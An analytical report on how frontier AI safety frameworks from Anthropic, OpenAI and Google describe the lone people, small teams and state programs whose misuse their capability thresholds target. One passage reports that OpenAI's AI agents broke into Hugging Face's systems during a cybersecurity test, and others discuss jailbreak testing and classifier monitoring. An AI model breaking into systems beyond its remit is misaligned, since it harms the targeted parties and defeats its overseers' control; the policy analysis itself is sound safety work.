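# Individuals, Small Teams and Organizations in the Capability Thresholds of Frontier AI Safety Frameworks

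## How capability thresholds describe the people who might misuse a model

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's published policy that links dangerous abilities in its models to the safeguards those abilities require. "Frontier" refers to the most capable models at a given time. The frameworks cover a short list of very large harms and leave other problems, such as biased answers, to other policies. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

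The first frameworks appeared in late 2023, according to *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), a technical report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. In May 2024 sixteen companies agreed at a summit in Seoul to publish frameworks, and four more joined later. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reports that twelve companies had published one by December 2025 and that nine of the twelve used capability thresholds. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and describe their thresholds in it. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI asks its signatories for measurable tiers of risk, defined by what a model can do.

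### What a threshold triggers

A capability threshold is a stated level of model ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards or make a stronger argument that the model is safe. The Frontier Model Forum calls this an "if-then" structure. It lets developers wait to add protections against abilities that no model yet has, while deciding in advance what to do when a model gains them.

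OpenAI uses two levels, "High" and "Critical". If a model reaches "High", OpenAI will not release it until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk, and staff must keep it under tighter security during development. "Critical" covers unprecedented routes to severe harm and requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI does not plan to release the model. OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be enough at that level, and committed to halting further development until it had.

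Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) follows similar logic but uses different procedures. Google's staff run "early warning evaluations", with an alert set slightly below the real threshold. If a model reaches a "critical capability level", the company prepares a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body must accept the safety case before the model goes to outside users. Google also recommends a level of security for the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who stole them could remove the safeguards.

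A developer can therefore still sell a model that crosses a threshold, but with more protection than a model that falls just short would need. A sentence or two of wording can determine whether that extra protection is required.

### Why a threshold needs a threat actor

A threat actor is the person, team or organization that the developer assumes will misuse the model. A threshold needs to describe this actor, not just list the dangerous things a model knows, because the same answer can help one person greatly and another not at all.

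Suppose a model explains, clearly and correctly, why a laboratory procedure keeps failing. The explanation might save a recent graduate months, but a specialist with twenty years of laboratory experience would already know it, and someone with no laboratory could not use it. The model's help is therefore close to zero for both the most and the least capable actors, and greatest for some of those in between. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, notes in its issue brief *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) that information alone may not be enough for an actor who lacks a laboratory or the materials.

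Developers decide which actors to consider through threat modeling, which means working out who might use a model, for what purpose and by which steps. The Frontier Model Forum's examples pair known chemical weapons with people of low or moderate skill, and novel biological weapons with highly skilled people. In Microsoft's risk tiers, as the Frontier Model Forum recorded them in May 2025, the rating for help with a known weapon rose as the person's skill fell. Some help for a PhD-level expert counted as medium risk, meaningful help for a medium-skilled person as high, and a marked lowering of the barriers for a low-skilled person as critical. The wording for the amount of help also changed slightly between tiers.

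If a model could carry out a whole attack unaided, the user's skill would hardly matter. Someone would still have to want the attack and pay for it, and with physical weapons someone usually has to handle materials too. OpenAI defines its thresholds to cover what a model might do on its own as well as what it might help someone do, and Google has a cyber threshold that mentions no actor. But all six developers whose biological thresholds the Frontier Model Forum tabulated include some kind of actor in them.

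### Uplift and the baseline

Uplift is how much access to the model increases a threat actor's chance of success or what the actor can do. The baseline is what the same actor could do without the model, so comparing a novice who has the model with an expert who lacks it does not measure uplift.

Developers disagree about which tools belong in the baseline. Google measures against a world without generative AI, and OpenAI against the tools available in 2021. Anthropic used online resources from 2023, while Amazon and Meta compared their models with whatever was publicly available at the time, according to the Frontier Model Forum. If the baseline moves, each new model is compared with the last one, and a series of small steps can add up to a large danger without any single step looking serious. The Forum calls this "risk creep". A baseline fixed to one year avoids this problem, but it becomes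 less and less like the conditions attackers actually face. The Forum treats the choice of baseline as an open question.

Developers describe the size of the uplift as "significant", "meaningful" or "material", and the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that each developer has to judge what the adjective means.

These baselines all cover the actor's tools but not the actor's colleagues, who matter just as much. A biologist who works with a programmer has less to gain from a model that writes code than a biologist working alone.

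### Four attributes of an actor

An actor description is the part of a threshold that specifies who the model helps. It can cover four attributes: the number of people, their skill, their resources (money, time and equipment), and their organization (how they divide work, who makes decisions, and whether the arrangement lasts).

*STIX v2.1* (2021), a standard format for sharing information about cyber threats, records an attacker's skill and resources in separate fields. OASIS Open, the standards body that publishes it, explains that a highly skilled attacker may have very few resources, while one with minimal skill might have those of an organized crime ring. Another field records whether the attacker is an individual, an informal group or a formal organization. In OASIS Open's worked example, *Identifying a Threat Actor Profile*, a fictional gang of credit card thieves is listed as "expert"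 for skill and "organization" for resources, with the type of entity recorded separately.

The actors below are also invented. They show how far the attributes can come apart.

| Actor | People | Skill | Resources | Organization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rich amateur | 1 | Low | High | None |
| Penniless expert | 1 | High | Low | None |
| Online crowd of novices | 200 | Low | Low | Loose |
| Three graduates with a shared plan | 3 | Medium | Low | Informal |
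| State laboratory | 50 | High | High | Formal |

A model that teaches well could greatly help a rich amateur who can buy equipment but does not know how to use it. It would do little for a penniless expert, who knows how to use the equipment but cannot buy it. A group of two hundred people who all lack the same piece of knowledge still lacks it, and the group also has to coordinate.

The attributes do not separate perfectly, since a rich amateur could hire a penniless expert. They also tend to occur together. State programs are usually large, skilled, well funded and well managed, which is why the phrase "state program" seems to describe the whole actor. Even OASIS Open's cyber standard mixes the attributes. Its resource scale runs from "individual" through "team" and "organization" to "government", so it uses words for people and structure to describe resources. "Individual" means the resources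 of an average individual, which leaves no place on the scale for a millionaire working alone.

RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, a study of how to protect AI research secrets, defines five levels of attacker capacity. The top level is an operation comparable to about 1,000 people with expertise ahead of the public state of the art, working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion and a state's infrastructure. This description covers the number of people, their skill, money, time and organization, and few capability thresholds are nearly as exact.

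### Lone person, small team, organization

Here, a lone person means one human acting without human collaborators, even if that person runs fifty AI agents. A small team is a few people who share a plan and divide the work, without the standing structure of an organization. An organization, such as a state program, has members, money, facilities and management that outlast any one project.

Terrorism researchers have long had trouble drawing the line between one person and a small group. *Lone-Actor Terrorism* (Bakker and de Roy van Zuijdewijn, 2015) reports on a workshop in The Hague where academics and practitioners tried to define the term and disagreed about whether to include groups of two or three. Those who wanted to count only single attackers thought that peers play a large part in drawing people into violence, so a person without peers is a different case. Their opponents cared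 more about whether the plotters communicate with the outside world, because a closed cell of two or three may give the authorities as little to notice as one person does. The project adopted a working definition that covers "a single perpetrator (or small cell)", partly because its researchers did not want to lose borderline cases while collecting data.

Later evidence gives the inclusive side some support. *An analysis of terrorist attack perpetrators in England and Wales* (Kenyon, Binder and Baker-Beall, 2024) compared 143 people convicted of extremist offences and treated pairs as a separate category. Lone attackers and pairs were both more likely than group attackers to have mental health issues. But a capability threshold depends on what people can do, and two people who resemble a lone attacker in temperament may still have twice the working hours and a second set of skills.

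Buying tools or help also blurs the line between an individual and a team. The least skilled targeted attackers in OASIS Open's standard rely on tools that other people wrote, but those toolmakers would not normally count as teammates. The best test of membership seems to be whether someone shares the plan. A supplier who doesn't know the purpose is not a collaborator, but a hired technician who guesses it and keeps working is harder to classify.

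Head count does not help much in distinguishing a small team from an organization. OASIS Open distinguishes an informal group from an organization by formal governance, and its example of an informal group is a distributed hacker group, which could be large. What OASIS Open calls a "team" has a leader and persists for a long time, so it is closer to an organization than the small team defined above. Eight people who rent premises together and keep working after their first project ends are somewhere between a small team and an organization, and any numerical cutoff would be arbitrary.

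### One threshold, word by word

A model reaches Google's threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons if it gives "low to medium resourced actors uplift in reference scenarios", resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale.

"Low to medium resourced" describes only an actor's resources, and does so loosely. It excludes a well-funded state program, but it doesn't specify a sum of money, a length of time or a list of equipment, and the framework's glossary has no entry for the phrase.

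The word "actors" specifies almost nothing about who might misuse a model. An actor could be one person or a group of forty, and the plural may only mean that there are many separate actors, each a single person. The word doesn't specify skill either, since an unfunded professor and a school-leaver with a little money both qualify. Nor does it specify how organized the actors are, although a modest budget rules out some kinds of organization.

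No adjective indicates how large the "uplift" must be, so the reader has to infer its size from the harm named at the end of the sentence. A footnote defines the baseline for "additional" as a world without generative AI.

The "reference scenarios" that Google's staff test models against may supply the missing attributes, since each scenario presumably involves some number of people. The framework does not describe the scenarios, so an outside reader cannot tell whether the testers had one person in mind or five.

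"Expected harm" is roughly the chance of each outcome multiplied by its size. It depends partly on how many actors might attempt misuse, so a slight uplift for a great many lone individuals could produce more expected harm than a large uplift for two or three teams. The number of actors is separate from the number of people in each one, but the word "actors" covers both.

The description of who might misuse a model also affects the safeguards. Google recommends only a moderate level of weight security for this threshold, partly because the low to medium resourced actors who would probably gain most are unlikely to be skilled at stealing weights. That reasoning would fail if the threshold described a state program.

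The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' biological thresholds share a common core, which concerns help to "individuals or groups with limited scientific expertise". This description specifies the people's level of skill but not their resources. It also refers to their number, but "individuals or groups" seems to allow any number of people.

So how many people do the frameworks mean? And does the number still matter once an AI model can do a colleague's work?

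## Individuals, teams and state programs in Anthropic's policy

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, calls its frontier safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. It published the first version in September 2023 and has revised it eight times since. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, 2026, and Anthropic still listed that version as current when it updated the policy's web page on December 2.

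The policy centers on a table of four capability thresholds. For each one, Anthropic lists its own plans and, in a separate column, what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It does not promise to follow the industry-wide recommendations if other developers don't, because it thinks that one company pausing while others carried on could make the world less safe. Under most of these recommendations, a developer should be able to argue that using the model or stealing its weights will not make certain people much more likely to cause a catastrophe.

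Two of the thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons. In its system cards, which describe the tests and safeguards for new models and are published with them, Anthropic calls these thresholds CB-1, for known weapons, and CB-2, for novel ones. A third threshold covers AI that automates research, and the fourth covers sabotage by AI systems themselves, which needs no human attacker. The weapons and research thresholds each have two descriptions of people, one in the threshold itself and one in the recommended safety argument.

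| Threshold | People in the threshold | People in the safety argument |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons (CB-1) | "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" | "individual users and relatively small teams" |
| Novel weapons (CB-2) | "a well-resourced team" | "threat actors", even "well-resourced and -staffed" ones |
| Automated research | "large, top-tier teams of human researchers", whose work the model takes over or speeds up | "No user or team of users", including those with the backing of leading states, and company insiders |

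### Where the units differ

For known weapons, the threshold and the recommended safety argument cover different people. The threshold refers to a "group", which can be any size, while the safety argument refers to a "relatively small team". A model that significantly helped a sect of sixty people, all with undergraduate science degrees, would cross the threshold, but the safety argument would not have to cover them because sixty people are hardly a small team. The safety argument is broader on skill. It applies to individual users of any skill, including a professor of virology working alone, while the threshold is limited to people with basic technical backgrounds.

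The descriptions may differ deliberately, because the threshold determines when a developer should act, while the safety argument concerns the people whom the safeguards must then stop. The difference also matters less in practice because one of Anthropic's main protections is a set of classifiers, which are AI models that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers. They can block an answer for sixty people as well as for one.

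The number of people matters more when they attack the safeguards, because sixty people can spend far more hours than one person looking for a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get around its protections. In *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic records a goal from February 2026 to build an internal method of finding jailbreaks that would at least match the hundreds of participants in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting weaknesses. Anthropic hoped this would help it stay ahead of "state-sponsored threat actors with large teams". In October, it reported that it had met the goal with an automated system.

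Anthropic is also more cautious about what it expects to achieve against stronger actors. For known weapons, it expects to keep meeting its industry-wide recommendation but does not guarantee this. For novel weapons, it plans to extend protections at least as strong as today's to more uses of its models, and to advise policymakers on detecting and responding to the worst threats. But it does not say it expects to meet its industry-wide recommendation for novel weapons, which calls for safeguards that hold up against well-funded and well-staffed attackers. Whether a team counts as "relatively small" therefore affects how much Anthropic expects to achieve against it.

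### How large is a "well-resourced team"?

In a footnote to the novel-weapons threshold, Anthropic gives the example of a well-resourced team that has "a program with millions of dollars available" and support from people with recent PhDs from leading universities. Anthropic says it means teams that real threat actors could realistically assemble.

The footnote is more exact than most actor descriptions because it gives an order of magnitude for the money and a level of training for the scientists. But it doesn't specify the number of people, or whether the scientists providing "support" belong to the team or only advise it. The team could therefore be two well-funded people with outside advisers who don't know the purpose, or a laboratory of thirty that includes the scientists.

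The word "program" suggests something closer to an organization, so the "team" in the novel-weapons threshold is probably larger and more formal than the "relatively small teams" in the safety argument for known weapons, though Anthropic uses the same noun for both. The footnote doesn't exclude states either, since a government could easily fund such a team.

Anthropic is clearer about the person the team lacks. A model crosses the threshold if it lets the team design and deploy a novel weapon that would otherwise have required recruiting a world-leading specialist. A second footnote suggests that there are perhaps hundreds of such specialists, but this figure doesn't indicate the team's size. In effect, the model replaces one very rare specialist, which also changes how to measure uplift.

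Some actors fall between the two weapons thresholds. Five people with doctorates in biology and $100,000 between them, for example, have more than basic technical backgrounds but far less than millions of dollars. A lone expert with the same savings is in a similar position. On a literal reading, a model that helped only people like these might not cross either threshold. But a model that significantly helps an expert may well help a science graduate too. The known-weapons threshold would then apply, and the safety argument that accompanies it would cover the lone expert and probably the team of five. The gap matters only if a model's help is too advanced for people with basic training to use.

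### People helped and people replaced

The research threshold also involves a number of people, in this case those whose work the model would do. Anthropic will consider it met if its models could replace all of its research scientists and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably because of automation. The replacement test involves a definite number of people, which Anthropic knows but the policy doesn't state.

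Anthropic's research threshold now refers to an entire research staff, but earlier versions used a much smaller unit. In 2024, one of the two ways to cross the threshold was to fully automate the work of a single entry-level researcher working remotely at Anthropic. In both cases, a reader can tell roughly how many people Anthropic means. The weapons thresholds have never been as clear about the people the model helps.

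The safety argument for automated research covers the widest range of attackers in the document. It includes any user or team of users, even with the support of a leading state, and malicious insiders up to the company's chief executive. A chief executive who abuses an internal model could be acting alone, but would have far more resources than people usually associate with the word "individual".

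### The wording from 2023 to 2026

In version 1.0 of its policy, from September 2023, Anthropic used "AI Safety Levels", or ASLs, to classify both models and safeguards. In version 2.0, it introduced the term "capability thresholds" and used ASLs only for safeguards. ASL-3, for example, is a set of protections against misuse and against theft of a model's weights.

Version 2.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) already contained the phrase "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds", and every later version of the threshold has kept it. An appendix explained that Anthropic would apply the threshold using a baseline of 2023 online resources and assuming that attackers had funding, up to a year to work, and no specialized expertise at the start.

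Those assumptions covered skill and, loosely, resources, but not the number of people or how they were organized, so even the time limit was ambiguous. In a year, one person can do one person-year of work, while a group of ten can do ten. Without the model's help, a project that needs four person-years of unskilled labor would be out of reach for the lone person but feasible for the group.

The appendix also replaced "and" with "or". In the main table, the model had to help people "create/obtain and deploy" a weapon, while in the appendix, help with "obtaining, producing, or deploying" one was enough. A team can divide these stages between its members, so help with one stage might be all it needs, but the same help would leave a lone person stuck at the next stage. The appendix wording is therefore more sensitive to help that benefits teams.

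Other parts of version 2.0 counted people or groups for different purposes:

- Anthropic justified the known-weapons threshold on the ground that such a model could greatly increase "the number of actors" able to cause this kind of damage. This is a count of attackers, not of the people in each.
- In testing whether a model had crossed a threshold, the company would consider techniques for improving the model's performance that a "moderately resourced group" could use. A test could therefore assume a group's technical effort even if the eventual user was one person.
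- Its security standard covered terrorist organizations, criminal hacker groups and corporate espionage teams, among others. It excluded about ten non-state actors with state-level resources and the most advanced hacking skills, along with state programs that targeted Anthropic specifically.

Anthropic could give a rough figure for the number of very strong hacking groups, but it gave none for the members of any group.

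### State programs arrive and leave

In March 2025 Anthropic added a higher threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons, CBRN-4, and the older threshold became CBRN-3. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), version 2.1, defined CBRN-4 as substantial uplift to "moderately resourced state programs (with relevant expert teams)".

In the appendix, however, the model had to help a team of people with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists come close to the abilities of a "world-class, state-backed bioweapons team". The people receiving help did not need to work for a state, whereas in the main table the recipient was a state program.

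If a private group of eight newly qualified biologists had used a model to reach that standard, the model would have crossed the threshold as the appendix defined it. It might not have crossed the threshold in the main summary table, because no state program was involved. The appendix probably had more weight because it contained what Anthropic called its current definition, but someone who read only the table would have had the wrong kind of actor in mind.

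Version 2.2 followed in May 2025 and mainly concerned security. Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of attackers the ASL-3 security standard had to protect against. Part of its reasoning, given in the changelog, was that the threats behind the known-weapons threshold involved "large numbers of users" with access to an unguarded model. These users would be more likely to get that access through a jailbreak that worked on almost any question than through theft.

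This is some of the best evidence for what Anthropic means by "individuals or groups", though it isn't a definition. The large numbers of users, the concern about the number of actors and the safety argument about "relatively small teams" all suggest many separate attackers, most of them alone or in small teams. However, the security standard for the same threshold also covered terrorist organizations, which can have hundreds of members.

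Anthropic completely rewrote the policy in version 3.0, in February 2026. The new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) omitted the appendix, so the known-weapons threshold no longer included assumptions about funding, time and starting expertise. Anthropic moved the detailed account of its threat models to Risk Reports, which it publishes every three to six months. The known-weapons threshold now covered only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophe, but it still referred to "individuals or groups".

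The higher threshold changed more. It now applied to significant help for "threat actors (for example, moderately resourced expert-backed teams)". It kept much of the 2025 wording, including the references to moderate resources and experts, but no longer mentioned states. Because the team was only an example, the threshold could still cover a state program or a brilliant scientist working alone. But the harm had to be far worse than a catastrophe such as COVID-19, which excluded many weapons that a small team might make.

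Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), released in April, left both weapons thresholds unchanged. In late May, Anthropic revised the novel-weapons threshold in version 3.3 "to better track the threat model of concern". That revision introduced the current wording about a well-resourced team and a missing specialist.

The May revision made the threshold stricter in some ways and looser in others. It changed the example of a team from moderately resourced to well-resourced, and narrowed general "help" to the ability to replace a specialist. It lowered the required harm to a level comparable to COVID-19 or worse. It also set the baseline as a world with the best AI models of 2023, whereas version 2.0 had used that year's online resources as the baseline for known weapons.

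Specifying a richer team makes the threshold easier to interpret. If the team already has millions of dollars and trained scientists, a failure cannot be due to a lack of money or basic skill, so testers can concentrate on the expertise that only the specialist would bring. But the wording no longer directly describes poorer or smaller actors. A model that could replace the specialist would cross the threshold whoever used it, but someone working alone might also need it to replace several other people.

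### How paraphrases change the unit

Few people read the policy itself when a new model comes out. They are more likely to read the system card or a summary, which do not always keep the policy's distinction between individuals, teams and state programs.

In the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic describes the known-weapons threshold as a model's ability to help "someone" with a basic technical background. This is the same skill level as in the policy, but the description omits groups. The earlier card for Claude Mythos Preview seems to have included them, since *CB Threat Models*, an outside reader's notes on that card, gives the CB-1 definition with the phrase "individuals or groups". The notes then summarize the threshold as help for "non-experts", which keeps the skill level but doesn't specify individuals or groups.

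The singular may be only a matter of style, since a singular word can also cover people acting together. But it could matter if evaluators took it literally. Suppose they found that one science graduate working with the model could not finish a dangerous project, but four graduates sharing the work could, and that the four would have failed without the model. The model would have crossed the threshold as the policy words it, but evaluators using the card's wording might conclude that it had not. The paraphrase can therefore make a model look safer, and someone who read only the paraphrase would not know that it left out groups.

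In May 2025, the company activated its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had determined whether the model needed them. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) still uses "individuals or groups" both times it restates the known-weapons threshold. In the restatement that follows the policy's main table, the threshold is met if a model helps people make "and" deploy a weapon. In the one that follows the appendix, it is met if a model helps them make "or" deploy one. A footnote lists the number of potential threat actors, but not the number of people within each actor, among the uncertainties that Anthropic would keep assessing.

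Summaries of the higher threshold have tended to emphasize larger actors. When Anthropic announced version 2.1 on its updates page, it described CBRN-4 as uplift for "moderately resourced state programs" and left out the team of entry-level biologists in the appendix. Anthropic later removed states from the threshold, but its public explanations have mentioned them since. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* justifies caution by citing "sophisticated actors" and a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. The page doesn't contradict the policy, because it explains safeguards and does not restate the threshold, but it could lead readers to think the policy describes a government rather than a team.

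These few documents do not establish a trend, but they tend to narrow the known-weapons actor to one person and expand the novel-weapons actor into a state. The small team is the easiest actor to leave out, although the policy explicitly includes it in its safety argument for known weapons.

The shift to "someone" has limited consequences for current Claude models, because Anthropic already plans to maintain or strengthen its ASL-3 protections against help with known weapons. If a dispute about the wording affected a decision, the policy would take precedence over a system card's summary. Under Version 3.4, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member in charge of carrying out the policy, also interprets it and would have to decide how many people a "group" or a "relatively small team" can contain.

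## How OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other developers state the number of people

Neither OpenAI nor Google uses the word "group" in its weapons thresholds, which avoids any dispute about a group's size. OpenAI mainly describes how skilled the attackers are, while Google describes their resources. Both also have cybersecurity thresholds that don't mention an attacker.

### OpenAI's novices and experts

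OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, last updated in April 2025, has two levels for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches "High" if it gives "novice" actors enough help to create known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". A model reaches "Critical" if it can enable "an expert" to develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or can do the whole job by itself.

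"Anyone" refers to one person, but "actors" is plural and could include groups. OpenAI probably used the plural because it expects many separate attackers. The harm it lists beside the threshold is a higher "likelihood and frequency" of terrorist attacks by "non-state actors", and attacks become more frequent when more people can carry them out. But "non-state actors" excludes only governments, so each attacker could be anything from a student working alone to an armed movement with thousands of members. The phrase also appears in the description of the harm, not in the threshold itself.

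So the High threshold seems to cover any number of people, including one, provided that they are all novices. Mixed groups are harder to classify. Suppose three science graduates persuade a retired specialist to advise them, and a model then teaches the graduates the laboratory work. Three of the four are novices, but the group knows far more than a novice does. OpenAI has no published rule on whether such a group counts.

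OpenAI's Critical threshold refers to "an expert" in the singular, which could make it harder to reach. If a project needs five kinds of specialist knowledge and each expert has a different one, a team of four experts needs a model that can supply the one missing kind, while a lone expert needs a model that can supply four. On a literal reading, only the more capable model would cross OpenAI's threshold. The weaker model might still cross Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons, which assumes a well-resourced team that lacks one world-leading specialist.

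Reading OpenAI's "expert" literally as one person may be too strict. Experts often run laboratories, and OpenAI doesn't say that its expert works alone. If the expert has a staff, the threshold covers a group of unknown size.

Elsewhere in its framework, OpenAI comes close to treating a fall in the number of people needed to cause harm as a danger in itself. It tracks a type of harm only if the harm is "net new", meaning that the same threat actor could not have caused it at the same scale and cost with the tools of 2021. If a disaster would have taken a team of six in 2021, and a model now lets one person cause it, it would be net new. OpenAI uses this criterion to choose which areas to track, but has not turned it into a threshold for a model that lets one person do what used to take six.

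### What OpenAI tests

OpenAI's evaluations also hint at the attacker it has in mind. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, then its most capable model. In the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI hypothesizes that the main obstacle for novices is a lack of laboratory skills, especially the tacit knowledge that people usually gain through practice. It suspects that the obstacles for experts who want to create something novel are ideas and design.

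To test for the High threshold, OpenAI compared Astra's answers with those of specialists on four sets of questions about laboratory work. On one set, Astra scored 56%, compared with an average of 22% for 36 virologists. Astra passed OpenAI's cutoff scores on three of the four sets, though it passed one of these only because OpenAI counted refusals as correct. As a precaution, OpenAI treated the model as High. It tested for the Critical threshold with four prediction tasks based on biological data, and Astra fell short on all of them.

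These tests show how good Astra's advice might be, but none includes a novice, so they cannot show whether one novice or five could act on it. OpenAI also draws on earlier studies in which people did laboratory work, but the obstacles it mentions all concern knowledge and skill rather than time or labor. The tests are therefore better suited to assessing how much Astra would help a person who lacks knowledge than one who has it but works alone.

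### Thresholds without an attacker

A model can also reach the Critical level for biological weapons if, once connected to tools and equipment, it can complete the full process of creating a threat "without human intervention". Someone still has to want the attack and set it up, so the smallest realistic actor is one person who contributes no skill.

OpenAI has a separate category, "long-range autonomy", for models that can act without anyone giving the order. It defines this as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, enough to cause a High-level harm, "without being directed by a human". This is one of the framework's research categories, which OpenAI studies but has not yet given thresholds. So "without human intervention" seems to mean that nobody has to help with the work, and "without being directed" that nobody has to ask for it.

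The Critical threshold for cybersecurity doesn't mention an attacker either. A model meets it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when "given only a high level desired goal", presumably by a person. OpenAI also warns, alongside this threshold, of catastrophe caused by "unilateral actors". This term describes how an attacker makes decisions, not its size. A government or a gang with a strong leader can act without anyone else's agreement, just as a lone hacker can.

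Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at this level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) repeats the formal conditions, but it also summarizes them as the ability to do such work "without a person guiding each step". This is weaker than requiring no human intervention, because it would still be true of a model that needed a person to step in at every tenth step. OpenAI probably chose this wording for readability, but it does not distinguish an attack with one active operator from an attack with none.

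Because the threshold doesn't specify an attacker, OpenAI's safeguards have to stop both malicious users and the model itself, if it takes harmful actions that nobody wanted. OpenAI had seen the second danger earlier in 2026, when its AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test that involved no human attacker.

To reach OpenAI's High level in cybersecurity, a model has to remove "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. A shortage of skilled staff is an obvious bottleneck, so the threshold may cover models that replace people. But OpenAI doesn't specify whose bottlenecks it means. A lone criminal may lack skilled colleagues, while a state agency with hundreds of operators may lack only new targets. As worded, the threshold would cover a model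 that removed either bottleneck alone.

A threshold that doesn't specify the attacker is easier to test, because evaluators can give the model a target and see whether it succeeds without deciding how many users to simulate. OpenAI's experts gave Astra a well-defended browser and operating system as targets, and it found previously unknown flaws in both and turned them into working attacks. Results like this are more direct evidence of capability than a score on questions about laboratory work.

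A threshold defined by the difficulty of an attack does not show who gains from the model, and it can also become outdated. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) notes that new vulnerabilities keep emerging and people keep patching old ones, so it is hard to set the level at which a cyber ability becomes extreme. OpenAI also distinguished between users when it released Astra, at first giving only a small group of testers access to its most advanced cybersecurity abilities and planning to extend access to more people working on defense.

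### A "small organization" appears

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is a second document with its own levels. It explains how the company meets its legal obligations in California and the European Union. It overlaps with the Preparedness Framework but does not replace it.

The harms in the newer document can be far smaller than those the Preparedness Framework counts as severe, and include a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in losses. In cybersecurity, the newer document introduces an organization, although one might expect it to pay more attention to lone people, since smaller harms are within reach of smaller attackers.

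Tier 2 of the cyber scale repeats most of the High threshold from the Preparedness Framework, including the bottlenecks and the two kinds of automation, but begins with a new condition, that the model provides "substantial capability uplift to small organizations". OpenAI does not define a small organization. The phrase could describe a criminal business with five members or forty, but would not normally include one person, or three friends who get together for a single attack.

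OpenAI may mean that even a small organization could now do what only large ones could do before. On that reading, help for a lone person would also count, as a more extreme case of the same change. Or OpenAI may think that an attacker needs at least a small organization to run large-scale attacks. The text fits either reading. A model that greatly helped lone criminals but added little to an organized gang could reach High in the Preparedness Framework but miss Tier 2 under a literal reading of that tier.

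The word "small" also sets an upper limit on the group's size, which the older wording didn't. The limit is reasonable because large criminal enterprises and states can already hire people to remove their bottlenecks. But a model that made a large state agency much more productive might do more damage than one that helped a small gang, and Tier 2 doesn't directly describe that case. Tier 3 uses the same wording as the Critical threshold and again mentions no attacker.

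The weapons tiers are closer to the Preparedness Framework. Tier 2 keeps "novice actors" and Tier 3 keeps "an expert", while Tier 1, the lowest, includes models that only lower barriers for "experts". The change from plural to singular is probably unintentional, but the skill levels do affect teams. Three experts who use a model to make a known weapon more quickly would fall under Tier 1, since they are not novices and the weapon is not novel. Anthropic's recommended safety argument for known weapons would cover the same three people, because it applies to small teams whatever their skill.

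### OpenAI's unfinished revision

These descriptions may change. In August 2026, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the Preparedness Framework no longer fitted the systems OpenAI was building. In its own, milder announcement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI promised to "evolve" the framework to cover monitoring, alignment and security throughout training as well as at release. The announcement contained no new thresholds.

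OpenAI kept using its existing thresholds. On September 1 it restated the Critical threshold for cybersecurity unchanged, and two days later it assessed Astra against the novice and expert thresholds of what it called its "current" framework. Late that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* set out guidelines for the evidence to require before a large training run continues, and mentioned a framework still in progress. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, covers containing, testing and monitoring models. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published replacement thresholds.

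The revision began with an incident that had no human attacker, and most of OpenAI's announcements since then concern the behavior of its own models. A new version may therefore focus more on AI systems acting alone than on the number of people who misuse them.

### Google's change from people to resources

Google DeepMind has changed how its Frontier Safety Framework describes attackers, moving away from individuals. It lists four versions of the framework, dated May 2024, February 2025, September 2025 and April 2026.

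Version 1.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework described individuals by their skill. Its biological thresholds covered models that could help a non-expert develop known threats or an expert develop novel ones, and a cybersecurity threshold covered models that could enable an amateur to carry out severe attacks. The weapons threshold in version 2.0 referred to a low-resourced actor. Versions 3.0 and 3.1 referred instead to "low to medium resourced actors".

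Over these versions, Google began describing attackers by their resources instead of their skill, changed the singular to the plural, and widened the level of resources from low to low or medium. Google DeepMind (2025) said that in version 3.0 it had "sharpened" its definitions to pick out the threats that need the strictest treatment. But the description of the attacker became broader, so any sharpening must have been in other parts of the threshold, such as the scale of the harm.

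In version 3.1, Google added an earlier warning level for these weapons, the "tracked capability level". It applies when a model creates a material risk of attacks that do significant harm, but less than the severe harm in the main threshold. Both levels refer to the same attackers, "low to medium resourced actors". Google thus lowered the required harm without considering smaller actors separately, even though a lone person is more likely to manage a smaller attack.

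Google's cybersecurity threshold no longer specifies an attacker. It refers only to enough uplift with "high impact cyber attacks" to cause additional harm at severe scale. Google mentions "well-resourced state actors" next to the threshold, but only as parties that might want to obtain such a model.

### What resources capture and what they miss

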